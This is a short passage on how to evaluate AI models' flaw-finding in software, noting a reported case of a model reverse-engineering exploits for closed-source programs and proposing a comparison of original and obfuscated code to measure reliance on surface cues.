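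Most of the source code that models search has its original names, comments and layout. Finding flaws in such code doesn't show which of these cues the model used, or whether it would find the same flaws without them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reverse-engineered exploits for closed-source software, where an attacker usually has only the compiled program. Source-level names are unlikely to explain that result, but compiled programs still contain error messages, calls to known libraries and a compiler's usual patterns. To measure how much such cues matter, a tester could give a model the same flawed programs in original and obfuscated form, with equal time and tools, and count the flaws found and the false alarms in each.
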